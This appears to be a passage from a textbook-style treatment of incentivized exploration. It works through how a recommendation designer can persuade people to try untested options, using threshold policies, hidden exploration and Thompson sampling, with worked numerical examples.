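Selective disclosure relies on noisy payoffs, so it cannot help in the running example. Option 1 pays everybody the same, so it never has an unlucky streak. A newcomer who sees no reports takes option 1, and one who sees any report learns exactly what option 1 pays. If it pays more than 0.4, nobody tries option 2, no matter which reports the designer shows to whom. The designer must either pay somebody to try option 2 or recommend it without showing the data.

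## The best recommendations for two options with fixed payoffs

A designer who recommends an option without showing the data can persuade people to try it when full disclosure would not. In the running example, the first person takes option 1, which pays between 0 and 1, and only the designer sees the result. The designer has announced that it will tell the second person "take option 2" if option 1 paid 0.8 or less, and "take option 1" otherwise. If she is told to take option 2, she infers that option 1 pays between 0 and 0.8, which is 0.4 on average. Option 2 is also worth 0.4 on average, so she is willing to try it. Under full disclosure, she would try option 2 only if option 1 paid 0.4 or less.

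If option 1 paid more than 0.8, the designer asks the third person to try option 2. She complies because she would get the same recommendation if the second person had found option 2 to be better, and this possibility is attractive enough. After three people, the designer knows both payoffs and can send everyone else to the better option. Expected regret for a crowd of 1,000 is about 0.5, compared with about 72 under full disclosure and 0.3 if the designer could give orders.

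Chakarov and colleagues, who devised the example, also adapt a scheme from Kremer and colleagues to test both options with at most three people. Kremer and colleagues worked out the best policy for any two options with fixed, independent payoffs R₁ and R₂, whose prior means are μ₁ and μ₂, with μ₁ ≥ μ₂. People know the policy and their own place in line, but they learn about the record only through the designer's message.

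### Why a bare recommendation is enough

The designer could send any message, such as a rating, a hint or part of the record, but by the revelation principle a bare recommendation can achieve whatever a richer message can. Slivkins gives a short proof. If several messages under some policy would lead a person to choose option 2, the designer can replace them all with "take option 2". Option 2 looked at least as good to her as option 1 after each of the old messages, so it still does when she doesn't know which of them she would have received. She makes the same choice as before and the designer learns the same thing from it, so nothing changes for the people after her.

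The reverse is not true, because adding detail to a recommendation, such as what option 1 paid, can ruin it.

Economists developed the principle in the 1970s, mostly for situations where everyone acts once, at the same time. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*, show that it can fail when people act in several stages and must also respond rationally to events that should never occur. They prove that it holds for a class of social learning games that includes Kremer and colleagues' model. The principle also assumes that people are Bayesian and trust the announced policy. Slivkins notes that real people may be reluctant to follow a recommendation given without supporting evidence, and a more detailed message could work better for them.

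Three more observations simplify the designer's problem. The first person always takes option 1, since the designer has nothing to tell her. Once the designer knows both payoffs, it is best to recommend the higher one to everybody, which also gives people more reason to follow recommendations. The designer only has to worry about whether people will accept "take option 2". Option 1 looks at least as good as option 2 on average over both recommendations, so if option 2 is at least as good for those who hear "take option 2", option 1 must be at least as good for those who hear "take option 1". The remaining problem is to decide, for each possible payoff of option 1, who should test option 2, meaning be the first to try it.

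### The second person

Persuading the second person is a case of Bayesian persuasion, in which one party chooses what information another receives in order to influence her decision. The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants a judge to convict, and the judge will convict if she thinks the defendant is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which investigation to run and must report the result honestly.

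An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. It incriminates 60% of all defendants, and half of these are guilty. That is just enough for the judge to convict them all, even though she knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation. Her verdicts are right 70% of the time, the same as if she had acquitted everybody without an investigation.

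The designer treats low payoffs of option 1 as the prosecutor treats guilty defendants, and mixes in as many higher payoffs as the second person will tolerate. Slivkins solves the case in which option 1 pays either a low amount v_L or a high amount v_H, with μ₂ between the two. The designer can get the second person to test option 2 with a probability of up to

(v_H − μ₁) / (v_H − μ₂)

whereas full disclosure achieves only (v_H − μ₁) / (v_H − v_L). For example, if option 1 is equally likely to pay 0.2 or 0.8 and option 2 is worth 0.4 on average, the probability rises from 50% to 75%. The designer recommends option 2 every time that option 1 paid 0.2 and half the time that it paid 0.8.

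Kremer and colleagues remark that their model becomes interesting with the third person. By then the designer, unlike the prosecutor, can offer the result of somebody else's test.

### What later people gain and risk

A later person who hears "take option 2" has to consider two possibilities. Somebody may already have tested option 2 and found it better, in which case she gains R₂ − R₁ by following the recommendation. Or the designer may want her to test it, in which case she loses R₁ − μ₂ on average. Let I_t be the set of option 1 payoffs at which the designer asks person t to run the test. Her incentive constraint is then

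E[(R₂ − R₁) · 1{tested earlier and R₂ > R₁}] ≥ E[(R₁ − μ₂) · 1{R₁ in I_t}]

with 1{…} as defined earlier. The left side is her expected gain from other people's tests, and the right side is her expected loss from her own. Both already include the probabilities of the two cases.

The left side depends only on what the designer asked of earlier people, so it sets the maximum expected loss the designer can ask person t to bear.

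The designer should use up each person's budget before asking the next person to run any tests. If person t can run some of person t + 1's tests, person t + 1 gets the better option in those cases instead of running the test herself.

The designer should also use the budgets on low payoffs of option 1 first. If option 1's payoff is μ₂ or less, testing option 2 involves no expected loss, so the second person tests it in all of those cases. Above μ₂, the expected loss from a test rises with option 1's payoff, and the test's value to later people falls because option 2 is less likely to be an improvement. In the example in the next subsection, if option 1's payoff is 1, a test has an expected loss of 1 and is worth 0.8 to each later person. If the payoff is 4, the expected loss is 4 and the test is worth only 0.05 to each later person.

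Kremer and colleagues prove that this order is best by swapping tests between two people. If a policy asks an earlier person to test at some high payoffs and a later person to test at some lower ones, they can swap some of these tests so that the earlier person's expected loss stays the same. She loses less by testing at a low payoff, so she can test with a higher overall probability. The people between the two benefit from a test more often, and each benefit is larger. Nobody becomes less willing to follow recommendations, and the total payoff rises.

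The best policy is therefore a list of rising thresholds i₂, i₃, i₄ and so on. The second person tests if option 1 paid i₂ or less, and person t tests if it paid more than the previous person's threshold and no more than i_t. In a very large crowd, the first threshold solves

E[R₁ | R₁ ≤ i₂] = μ₂

and each later one follows from the one before:

E[(R₂ − R₁) · 1{R₁ ≤ i_t and R₂ > R₁}] = E[(R₁ − μ₂) · 1{i_t < R₁ ≤ i_{t+1}}]

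This continues until somebody's budget covers all the payoffs that remain.

### A worked example

In Kremer and colleagues' example, R₁ is uniform between −1 and 5, and R₂ is uniform between −5 and 5, so the prior means are 2 and 0. Under full disclosure, somebody tests option 2 only if option 1's payoff is negative, which has a probability of 1/6.

The second person's threshold is 1, because payoffs between −1 and 1 average zero. For later people, suppose option 1 paid r. Option 2 then beats it with probability (5 − r)/10, and by (5 − r)/2 on average, so knowing both payoffs is worth (5 − r)²/20 to each person. Averaging over R₁, and counting only payoffs up to i_t, gives a budget of (216 − (5 − i_t)³)/360. The expected loss from testing between i_t and i_{t+1} is (i_{t+1}² − i_t²)/12. Setting the two equal gives

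i_{t+1}² = i_t² + (216 − (5 − i_t)³) / 30

Starting from 1, the thresholds for persons 3, 4 and 5 are 2.46, 3.57 and 4.45. For person 6 the formula gives 5.20, which is more than option 1 can pay, so she tests in all the remaining cases. The appendix to the published paper gives a threshold of 3.23 for person 3, mainly because one weight omits the chance that R₂ exceeds R₁. With a threshold of 3.23, person 3 would do better to ignore the recommendation.

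| Person | Tests option 2 if option 1 paid | Probability of this | Chance that "take option 2" is a request to test | Average payoff | Average payoff under full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | – | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | −1 to 1 | 33% | 100% | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| 3 | 1 to 2.46 | 24% | 59% | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 2.46 to 3.57 | 18% | 43% | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 3.57 to 4.45 | 15% | 34% | 2.00 | 2.25 |
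| 6 | 4.45 to 5 | 9% | 23% | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| 7 and later | – | – | 0% | 2.60 | 2.25 |

When person 3 is told to take option 2, she is more likely than not to be the first to try it. She still follows the recommendation, because she loses 1.73 on average if she is the first and gains 2.53 if someone else has already tried it.

Persons 2 to 5 get the same average payoff as if they had ignored the designer and taken option 1, because the designer uses their budgets in full. This leaves each of them indifferent between following "take option 2" and refusing. A designer who doubts that indifferent people will comply can lower the thresholds slightly, with little loss. Persons 2 to 6 would be better off under full disclosure, but they accept the recommendations because the designer does not offer it. Almost all the benefit goes to people later in the sequence.

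### When to stop testing

In a small crowd, some tests are not worth their cost. If n people are still to come after the tester, a test at payoff r raises the total only if

n × E[max(R₂ − r, 0)] > r − μ₂

With n = 100 in the example, this holds as long as option 1 pays no more than about 4.1. If option 1 paid 4.5, the tester would give up 4.5 on average, and the next 100 people would gain 0.0125 each, or 1.25 in total.

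Each person's threshold is therefore the lower of the one from the recursion and this cutoff. The cutoff falls as fewer people remain, so once it is the lower of the two, nobody later runs a test. In a crowd of exactly 100, persons 2 to 4 keep the thresholds in the table. Person 5 tests option 2 only if option 1's payoff is at most about 4.07, and nobody tests it if the payoff is higher. A designer who could give orders would also leave option 2 untested if option 1's payoff were much higher than 4.07.

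### Why the average loss shrinks like 1/T

However large the crowd, only a few people ever have to test. To see why, let α be person 3's budget. Later budgets are at least as large, since people benefit from more and more earlier tests. Everyone from the third person on who uses her whole budget therefore bears an expected loss of at least α. The total loss to be shared out among them is at most

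E[R₁ − μ₂] = μ₁ − μ₂

because the second person's tests cost nothing on average. At most (μ₁ − μ₂)/α people can use up their budgets in this way. Counting the first two people and the last tester, whose budget may be more than she needs, nobody after place

3 + (μ₁ − μ₂)/α

has to test. In the example α is 0.42, so the formula gives 7.7. This rules out tests after person 7, and the last tester is in fact person 6. Kremer and colleagues state the bound without the 3, which gives 4.7 and is slightly too low here.

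After the last tester, everybody gets the better option, just as they would if the designer could give orders. The total shortfall from the first best therefore comes from a fixed number of early people and stays below a fixed amount as the crowd grows. In a crowd of T people, the average shortfall per person shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

In the example, a designer who could give orders to a very large crowd would make the second person test option 2 almost regardless of option 1's payoff. That person would get 0 on average, and everyone after her would get 2.60. The best recommendations spread the tests over five people instead, which lowers the crowd's total payoff by only about 0.23 compared with the first best. For a crowd of 1,000, full disclosure would lower it by about 345.

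### People who do not know their place in line

The designer has to spread out the tests because the second person knows that she is second and that nobody has tested option 2 before her. If nobody knows their place, and everyone considers every place equally likely, the designer can achieve the first best. Each person's expected payoff from following the recommendations is then the average payoff of the whole crowd. If she ignored the recommendation and took option 1, she would get μ₁ on average. The first best is at least as good, because the designer could have ordered everybody to take option 1, so she has no reason to refuse the recommendation.

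Kremer and colleagues also study the case in between, where people know roughly when they arrive. A driver may know whether she is travelling before, during or after the rush hour, but not how many drivers went before her. The model divides the line into blocks, and everyone knows which block they are in but considers every place in it equally likely. Under the best policy, only the first person in each block ever tests, because an early test benefits the rest of the block and makes all its members more willing to comply.

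In the example, very little uncertainty about people's places in line is enough to increase testing. Suppose the first person knows her place, but persons 2 and 3 cannot tell which of them comes first. Person 2 will then test option 2 if option 1 paid up to 2.80, compared with up to 1 if she knew her place. If persons 2 to 6 cannot tell their places apart, person 2 will test option 2 no matter what option 1 paid. Testing in every case lowers the tester's payoff by 2 on average and raises the payoffs of the other four by 0.6 each, or 2.4 in total. Each of the five is more likely to be one of the four who gain than to be the tester, so each is willing to follow the recommendation.

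Merging neighbouring blocks always makes the best policy more efficient, so a designer wants people to know as little as possible about their place. However, people in a block have a reason to spend effort finding out where they are. If this is a concern, the designer can use the thresholds for people who know their exact place, which make such effort pointless. In *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration*, Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth (2026) use uncertainty about arrival to get even people with different priors to comply.

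### Noisy payoffs and more options

Kremer and colleagues extend the policy to noisy payoffs by replacing each person with a block of people who all receive the same recommendation. The first block takes option 1, and the designer compares its average payoff with a list of thresholds to decide which later block should test option 2. In a crowd of T people, with blocks of T^(2/3) × ln T, the average loss per person compared with always choosing the better option is of order ln T / T^(1/3). This loss tends to zero as T grows, but much more slowly than with fixed payoffs. The blocks are also very large, with about 138,000 people each in a crowd of a million. Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration*, call this result preliminary and develop more general methods.

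When results are noisy, full disclosure can lead people to abandon an option before they know whether it is worse, as in a case that Kremer and colleagues mention. An Israeli court ordered the government to reveal the outcomes of child liver transplants in public hospitals. The evidence was far from statistically significant, but parents overwhelmingly preferred to have the operation abroad, and transplants in Israel virtually stopped. That left little chance to find out whether the early results had been bad luck.

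With more than two options, the best policy is harder to find even if payoffs are fixed. *Optimal Algorithm for Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (Cohen and Mansour, 2018) solves a case in which option 1 pays −1, 0 or 1 and every other option pays −1 or 1. The problem is difficult when option 1 paid 0 and every other option has a negative prior mean. A recommendation of option 2 can have three explanations. The designer may know that option 2 pays 1, may know that option 1 paid −1, so that option 2 can't be worse, or may know that option 1 paid 0 and want option 2 tested.

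Payoffs of 0 are all alike, so the designer cannot use a threshold to decide which option each person should test. The best policy randomly chooses who will test each option if a test is needed, and it never assigns two options to the same person. It finishes testing the options with higher prior means before it starts on those with lower ones. Cohen and Mansour extend the solution to the case where option 1 can pay any amount between −1 and 1.

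### Where to spend a budget

A designer who also has some money should spend all of it on the second person. The money can persuade her to test option 2 at payoffs of option 1 where the designer would otherwise have to leave the test to a later person. Everyone in between then benefits from the result and is more willing to run other tests.

In the example, an expected payment of 0.5 raises the second person's threshold from 1 to 2.65, which is higher than the third person's threshold without payments. A payment of 2, the difference between the two prior means, is enough to make the second person test option 2 regardless of what option 1 paid, and so achieves the first best in a very large crowd. But it raises the crowd's total payoff, not counting the payment itself, by only 0.23. The payment is therefore worth making only if the transfer itself costs little, for example because the designer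 doesn't have to fund it with a tax that distorts other choices.

### Option 1 must be able to disappoint

The whole scheme depends on the possibility that option 1 pays less than option 2's prior mean:

Pr(R₁ < μ₂) > 0

Otherwise, no policy that relies on messages alone can persuade anyone to give up a better payoff by testing option 2. Suppose R₁ is uniform between 1 and 5 and R₂ is still uniform between −5 and 5. Option 1 then always pays more than option 2's average of 0. If the second person is told to take option 2, she knows this must be a request to test it and that she should expect to lose by complying, so she refuses. The third person can work this out, so she knows that nobody has tested option 2, and she refuses for the same reason. So does everyone after her, even though option 2 is better 20% of the time.

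Recommendations can get option 2 tested even if R₁ is rarely negative. If R₁ is uniform between −0.1 and 5, it is negative only 2% of the time, so under full disclosure somebody tests option 2 in only 2% of crowds. Under the best recommendations, the second person's threshold is only 0.1, but her tests give the third person a small budget, the third person's tests give the fourth a larger one, and the thresholds keep rising. In a very large crowd, person 10 tests in all remaining cases, only four places later than in the original example.

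Slivkins proves a version of this condition that also covers noisy and correlated payoffs. It requires that some possible series of results from option 1, however unlikely, would make option 2 look better. With correlated payoffs, the condition can fail even if option 1 sometimes does very badly. For example, suppose option 1's lead over option 2 is positive on average and independent of what option 1 pays. A bad result for option 1 then lowers people's estimate of option 2 by just as much, so they have no reason to switch.

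## Noisy payoffs: a few trials hidden among many good recommendations

A single trial shows the designer everything about an option if payoffs are fixed, but very little if they are noisy. Suppose restaurant A satisfies 50% of its diners and restaurant B 60%. After one visit to each, there is a 20% chance that A looks better and a 50% chance that they look equally good. Even after 100 visits to each, there is about a 7% chance that A has the higher average. The designer therefore needs many trials of option 2 and has to judge from the results when to stop. Kremer and colleagues' blocks of people follow a schedule fixed in advance and only suit enormous crowds. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration*, by Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, proposes a more flexible method, in which the designer mixes a few tests at random into a larger number of honest recommendations.

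### Learning when the designer can give orders

A designer who can give orders needs only a bandit algorithm, a rule that picks the next person's option from the results so far. In a simple one that Slivkins describes, the designer sends people to the two options at random and keeps a confidence interval for each, a range that very probably contains the option's true average payoff. In a crowd of T people, an option's interval after n visits extends √(2 log T / n) on either side of its average so far. Once the intervals no longer overlap, the designer sends everyone else to the option with the higher one.

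In a crowd of a million, the race takes about 440 visits to each restaurant if they satisfy 30% and 80% of diners, and about 11,000 if they satisfy 50% and 60%. Visits to the worse restaurant lead to about 220 fewer good meals with the wide gap and 1,100 fewer with the narrow one. In general, if the average payoffs differ by Δ, the race takes a number of visits proportional to log T / Δ², and each visit to the worse option loses Δ on average, so regret is of order log T / Δ. Regret never exceeds the order of √(T log T), because when Δ is too small for the race to end, each mistake loses little.

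This is adaptive exploration, because the results determine how much the designer tests. With the wide gap, a fixed schedule of 10,000 visits to each restaurant would lose 5,000 good meals, since it would keep sending people to a restaurant that was plainly worse.

People would not follow the race's recommendations voluntarily. At the start, the race picks options at random, so "take option 2" gives no information about either option, and anyone who receives that recommendation should take option 1.

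### Why people accept a small share of tests

In hidden exploration, the designer makes a random draw for each person. With a small probability ε, it recommends the option it wants to test. Otherwise, it recommends the option that looks better given its data. The person knows this rule and ε, but sees neither the data nor the outcome of the draw.

Let μ₁ and μ₂ again be the unknown average payoffs, with option 1 ahead by d in the prior means. The expected advantage of option 2, given the designer's data, is

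G = E[μ₂ − μ₁ | data]

The person doesn't know G, but she knows how likely each value is. Let V = E[G; G > 0] be the average of G over all possible data, counting negative values as zero. Slivkins's lemma says that people will follow the recommendations if

ε < V / 3

As with fixed payoffs, the proof only has to cover the recommendation "take option 2". She can hear it in two ways. If the designer is recommending what looks best, she hears it exactly when G is positive. This adds (1 − ε)V to her expected gain from following the recommendation.

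If the designer is running a test, the worst rule for her is one that recommends option 2 exactly when G is negative. Let W be the average size of the negative values of G, counting positive values as zero. A test then costs her at most W on average, so she should comply if

(1 − ε)V > εW

As with any martingale, the average of G must equal its value under the prior, so V − W = −d, or W = V + d. Substituting this into the inequality gives

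ε < V / (2V + d)

Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so V and d are at most 1 and the denominator is at most 3, which proves the lemma. In fact, 2V + d equals V + W, the average absolute value of G. This cannot exceed 1, so ε < V would be enough.

### How much testing the example allows

In the running example, the first person takes option 1, which pays r, so G = 0.4 − r. G is positive 40% of the time, averaging 0.2 when it is, so V = 0.08. G is negative 60% of the time, averaging −0.3 when it is, so W = 0.18.

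| Rule for setting ε | Formula | Highest ε in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Lemma | V / 3 | 2.7% |
| Sharper inequality from its proof | V / (2V + d) | 31% |
| Exact limit if every test is of option 2 | V / (V + d) | 44% |

The lemma is so conservative because it divides by 3, the largest value the denominator could have, when the actual value is 0.26. The sharper inequality holds for every testing rule, including one that recommends option 2 only when it looks worse. A designer who always tests option 2 also recommends it in the 40% of tests where it looks better. Each test then lowers the person's payoff by 0.1 on average instead of 0.18, so the designer can run more tests.

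At the limit of 44%, a person who hears "take option 2" is exactly indifferent. Option 2 has a 60% chance of looking better to the designer, by 0.2 on average, and a 40% chance of looking worse, by 0.3 on average. At the lemma's limit of 2.7%, the chance that it looks worse is only about 4%.

Even at 44%, random tests are less efficient than the thresholds that are best for fixed payoffs. The second person hears "take option 2" 67% of the time, compared with 80% under the policy that recommends it whenever option 1 paid 0.8 or less. Both policies leave her indifferent, but random tests sometimes happen when option 1 paid close to 1, which is when a test sacrifices the most expected payoff. The advantage of random tests is that the proof works for any kind of data, including long series of noisy results, and for correlated payoffs.

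Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, calls it essential that the tests use no information that the honest recommendations ignore. Suppose the testing rule had access to option 2's payoff and recommended option 2 only when that payoff was zero. In the example, the average loss from a test would then be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is more than W, and people would refuse to comply at ε = 30%, although the sharper inequality allows it. The lemma's own limit of ε = V/3 would still be safe, because the gain from the honest recommendations would outweigh the loss from the tests even if every test lost the full 1.

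### How many results to collect first

With noisy payoffs, the designer usually needs more than one result from option 1 before testing option 2. Suppose option 1 satisfies an unknown share of diners, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and option 2's share is independent and averages 40%. If z of the first n diners at option 1 are satisfied, its expected share becomes (z + 1)/(n + 2). If the first diner is dissatisfied, that share falls from 50% to 33%, which makes option 2 look better.

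| Initial visits to option 1 | V | Highest ε for any testing rule | Highest ε if every test is of option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.033 | 20% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.050 | 25% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.060 | 27% | 38% |
| 10 | 0.070 | 29% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.079 | 31% | 44% |

A few visits are enough here because people know so little about option 1. Suppose instead that they start as if they had seen ten good and ten bad meals there, so that its expected share after n visits is (z + 10)/(n + 20). Five bad meals in a row would bring it down only to 40%, level with option 2, so the designer needs at least six visits. For an arbitrary testing rule, ε can be at most about 0.4% after exactly six visits and about 9% after a very large number.

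### Plugging in any bandit algorithm

The full method repeats the random draw for each person and leaves the choice of tests to a bandit algorithm:

1. The first N₀ people take option 1.
2. For each later person, with probability ε, the designer asks the algorithm which option it would try next, recommends that option and reports the result back to the algorithm.
3. Otherwise, the designer recommends the option that looks better on the results from the first N₀ people and from all the tests so far.

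The lemma holds for every testing rule, so the algorithm can be the race or any other. It runs exactly as if the people in the tests were the only people.

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* presents this as a simplified form of the original method in *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration*, which divides people into groups of L. To collect the first results on option 2, the designer recommends it to one randomly chosen member of each group and recommends the option that looked better after the initial visits to the others. People comply if there are enough initial visits and L is at least 1 + d/V. After 100 initial visits in the noisy example, this minimum is 2.27, so groups of three are large enough. The designer can collect 100 results on each option from 400 people.

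A value of ε that works right after the first N₀ people also works for everyone later, because V never falls as the designer gets more data. The designer could ignore a new result and recommend option 2 in the same cases as before, which would keep the average gain at V. By using the result, the designer can drop cases where option 2 now looks worse and add cases where it now looks better, and neither change can lower the average gain. In the running example, V rises from 0.08 to 0.2 once the designer knows both payoffs, and the sharper limit on ε rises from 31% to 40%. Slivkins mentions a refinement that uses this to test more often over time.

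As with fixed payoffs, the designer must keep the results to itself along the way.

The algorithm can serve goals other than finding the best option. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* suggests that a designer might want to find the worst option so that a regulator can ban it. In a medical trial, the designer might also care about the cost of treatments, which patients have no reason to consider when the trial is free. People still expect to do at least as well by following the recommendations as by ignoring them, but the lemma doesn't guarantee that the tests benefit the crowd.

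### What the tests cost the crowd

An honest recommendation is at least as good on average as whatever the algorithm would have tried at that moment. The crowd therefore loses no more per person than the people in the tests do, which leads to the bound

regret ≤ N₀ + (1/ε) × E[the algorithm's own regret over N tests]

The first term accounts for the initial visits to option 1, each of which loses at most 1. N is the number of tests, about ε(T − N₀). The factor 1/ε scales the loss in the tests up to the whole crowd.

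If the algorithm's own regret grows like √N, the second term is of order √(T/ε). Ignoring constants and logarithms, a crowd of a million would have a regret of 1,000 if the designer could give orders and 2,000 if it hid its tests at ε = 25%. At ε = 2.7%, the lemma's limit in the running example, regret would be about 6,100. So using the lemma's limit when the sharper one is available can make learning considerably slower.

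This bound is an average over the prior, so it says little about particular payoffs that people thought unlikely. For a second algorithm, *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* gives a bound that holds for every possible set of average payoffs:

regret ≤ C + c₀ × min((m/Δ) log T, √(m T log T))

Here m is the number of options and Δ is the gap between the best and the second best. The first term in the minimum applies when the gap is wide, and regret then grows only like log T. The second term limits regret when the gap is narrow. The constant c₀ is the same for all priors. Bandit algorithms that can dictate each choice have a bound of the same form without C, and none can improve on it by more than a logarithmic factor.

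C measures the loss from having to persuade people, and it can be arbitrarily large. The paper describes C as depending only on the prior, but in the proof the number of initial results on each option has to grow in proportion to log T. C therefore grows slowly with the size of the crowd, but this does not change the √T rate.

The second algorithm is a version of the race. People are willing to follow it once the designer has enough initial results. By then, a clearly better option has almost certainly won, and a clearly worse one has dropped out. The race continues only if the options are close, so people who are part of a test lose little. With two options, someone told to take option 2 gains more from the chance that it has won than she loses from the chance that the race is still on.

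This algorithm also needs less knowledge of people's beliefs. It estimates payoffs from plain averages, so the designer only has to know how people rank the options beforehand, the lowest prior mean to within a factor of two, and a number of initial results that is large enough. Overestimating this number keeps people willing to comply but increases regret. People can have different priors as long as they agree on the ranking and their priors fit the designer's settings. Ramalingam and colleagues point out that this still requires a substantial amount of shared belief.

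### Which priors make testing possible

Hidden exploration needs V to be positive, so some possible run of results from option 1 must make option 2 look better. Formally, there must be a number of visits n for which

Pr(E[μ₂ − μ₁ | first n results from option 1] > 0) > 0

If this holds, the designer can set N₀ to that n and find a suitable ε. If it fails, no policy based on messages alone can get option 2 tested, for the same reason as with fixed payoffs.

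The condition is necessary only if indifferent people take option 1, as Slivkins assumes. Suppose option 1 pays either 0.4 or 0.8, and option 2's payoff is independent of option 1's and averages 0.4. Option 2 never looks strictly better than option 1 before someone tries it, but a person who follows recommendations when indifferent would try it whenever option 1 had paid 0.4.

If the priors are independent, the condition is the same with noise as with fixed payoffs. Option 1's true average must have some chance of being below option 2's prior mean. If everyone is certain that option 1 satisfies at least half its diners, no run of bad meals can lower their estimate below 50%, and they will never try an independent option 2 that they expect to satisfy 40%. Selective disclosure, by contrast, can exploit unlucky streaks because people in that model go by the averages they see.

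With correlated priors, testing option 2 can be possible even if option 1 is certain to be better than option 2's prior mean. Suppose there is an 80% chance that restaurant 1 satisfies 60% of diners and restaurant 2 satisfies 30%, and a 20% chance that the rates are 50% and 90%. Option 2's prior mean is 42%, which is below option 1's rate in both cases. But each bad meal at option 1 multiplies the odds of the second case by 1.25. After five bad meals in a row, which happens about 1.4% of the time, option 2 looks better, and that is enough for the designer to start hiding tests of it.

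## What the incentive constraint costs when there are many options

A designer who needs people's consent learns more slowly than one who can give orders. Sellke and Slivkins (2020), in *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration*, call this loss the price of incentives. They measure it by extra regret, or by the number of people who must choose before the designer has a given number of results for every option.

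If the best algorithm that can give orders has regret R, a policy that people will follow has

regret = αR + β

Hiding tests among honest recommendations mainly raises α. In the earlier example with ε = 2.7%, hiding them multiplied regret by about six, and it would do so in a larger crowd too. A fixed β matters less as the crowd grows. The version of the race that people will follow avoids a large α, but the number of initial results it needs can grow exponentially with the number of options, K.

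### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, recommends each option with the probability that it is best, given the data so far. If option 2 has a 30% chance of being best, the designer recommends it 30% of the time. Tests of poor options therefore become rarer as evidence accumulates. Thompson sampling's regret, averaged over the prior, is at most of order √(KT), which no algorithm can improve on in the worst case.

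Sellke and Slivkins proved that if the priors are independent, people will follow Thompson sampling once the designer has enough results on every option. Before then, they may not. Suppose people believe restaurant 1 is equally likely to satisfy any share of its diners. They would believe the same about restaurant 2, but they know of one good meal and two bad ones there, which lowers its expected share to 40%. If the designer has no other data, Thompson sampling recommends restaurant 2 to 40% of people, whatever its true quality. Following that recommendation would lower a diner's chance of a good meal from 50% to 40%, so she refuses.

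Now suppose the designer has seen one more meal at each restaurant. It still recommends restaurant 2 to 40% of people on average, but to 71% if only restaurant 2's meal was good and 14% if only restaurant 1's was. The expected gains and losses from following a recommendation of restaurant 2 now cancel exactly, so people are barely willing to comply, and more results can only make them more willing.

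The general proof compares the designer with one who knows the true payoffs. Given the data, Thompson sampling recommends option i exactly as often as option i is in fact the best. If a person follows "take option i" instead of taking option j, her expected gain, multiplied by the probability of hearing that recommendation, is therefore

E[(m_i − m_j) · 1{option i is best}]

where m_i and m_j are the designer's estimates of the two average payoffs. Let δ_i be the prior probability that option i is best, and let ε now stand for the smallest value of E[max(μ_i − μ_j, 0)] over all pairs of options. If the estimates were exact, the expression would be at least δ_i × ε. With N results on each option, estimation errors change it by at most the order of δ_i × √(log(1/δ_i)/N). It is therefore enough for N to be of order

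log(1/δ) / ε²

where δ is the smallest of the δ_i. In the restaurant example, this gives 92 times an unspecified constant, although a single result from each restaurant is enough. The formula shows how the requirement grows, but a designer shouldn't use it to set the number.

N does not depend on the size of the crowd, so the incentive constraint adds a one-time amount to regret. N grows at most in proportion to K if the priors come from a fixed, finite family that meets a mild condition. For Beta distributions, a common family of priors, it grows only like log K as long as nobody's initial beliefs are too strong. Sellke and Slivkins suggest that a platform could pay for the initial results by charging each restaurant an entry fee. If all options have the same prior mean, Thompson sampling needs no initial results.

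The designer must decide in advance when to switch to Thompson sampling. If the designer switched as soon as there was enough data, the timing could reveal the test results.

### Each test pays for more tests

A designer who cannot pay for the initial results has to get them by recommending options to people. As with the thresholds for two options, each test lets the designer ask later people to do more tests.

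The effect is easiest to calculate in Cohen and Mansour's model of fixed payoffs. Suppose option 1's payoff is −1 with probability 10%, 0 with probability 60% and 1 with probability 30%. Option 2's payoff is 1 with probability 30% and −1 with probability 70%, for an average of −0.4. The designer has to ask someone to test option 2 only if option 1's payoff was 0.

When person 2 hears "take option 2", option 1 may have paid −1, and this possibility is worth 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 to her. A test costs her 0.4 on average, so the designer can ask for one with probability 0.06/0.4 = 15%. Person 3 also benefits from the chance that person 2 ran a test and found a payoff of 1. That adds 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045 and raises her probability of running the test to 26%. In general, if option j pays 1 with probability p_j and otherwise −1, each person can test it

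(1 − p_j) / (1 − 2p_j)

times as often as the person before. This factor is 1.75 for option 2. The total reaches 60%, the probability that a test is needed, with person 4.

If option 3 pays 1 with probability 20%, its factor is 1.33, and one of persons 3 to 7 tests it. Cohen and Mansour use a single random number between 0 and 1 to choose who tests each option. If the number is 0.5, person 3 tests option 2 and person 6 tests option 3. Separate draws might pick the same person for both tests, or send somebody to option 3 before anyone had tried option 2. Cohen and Mansour prove that no other acceptable policy discovers the payoffs sooner, and that in a large crowd none achieves a higher total payoff. In a small crowd, the designer should stop asking for tests of option 3 when fewer than three people remain to benefit.

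Sellke and Slivkins use the same compounding for noisy payoffs. Suppose that, with probability p, the designer has already run a batch of trials on option 2. In that case it recommends whichever option did better in the trials, and the chance of being sent to a better option 2 raises a person's payoff by λ on average. This contributes pλ to her expected gain from following "take option 2". A new trial lowers her expected payoff by at most 1, so the designer can start a new batch with probability pλ, which multiplies p by 1 + λ.

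If p starts at 0.001 and λ is 0.1, p reaches 1 after 73 rounds. If the designer added only the first increment of 0.0001 each round, p would take 9,990 rounds to reach 1. The starting probability comes from the rare case in which every early result on option 1 is bad, which makes option 2 look better.

The argument requires p to be the same whatever the true payoffs are, because otherwise people could learn something about the options just from knowing that the trials had taken place. The designer therefore has to leave some of its data out of these calculations.

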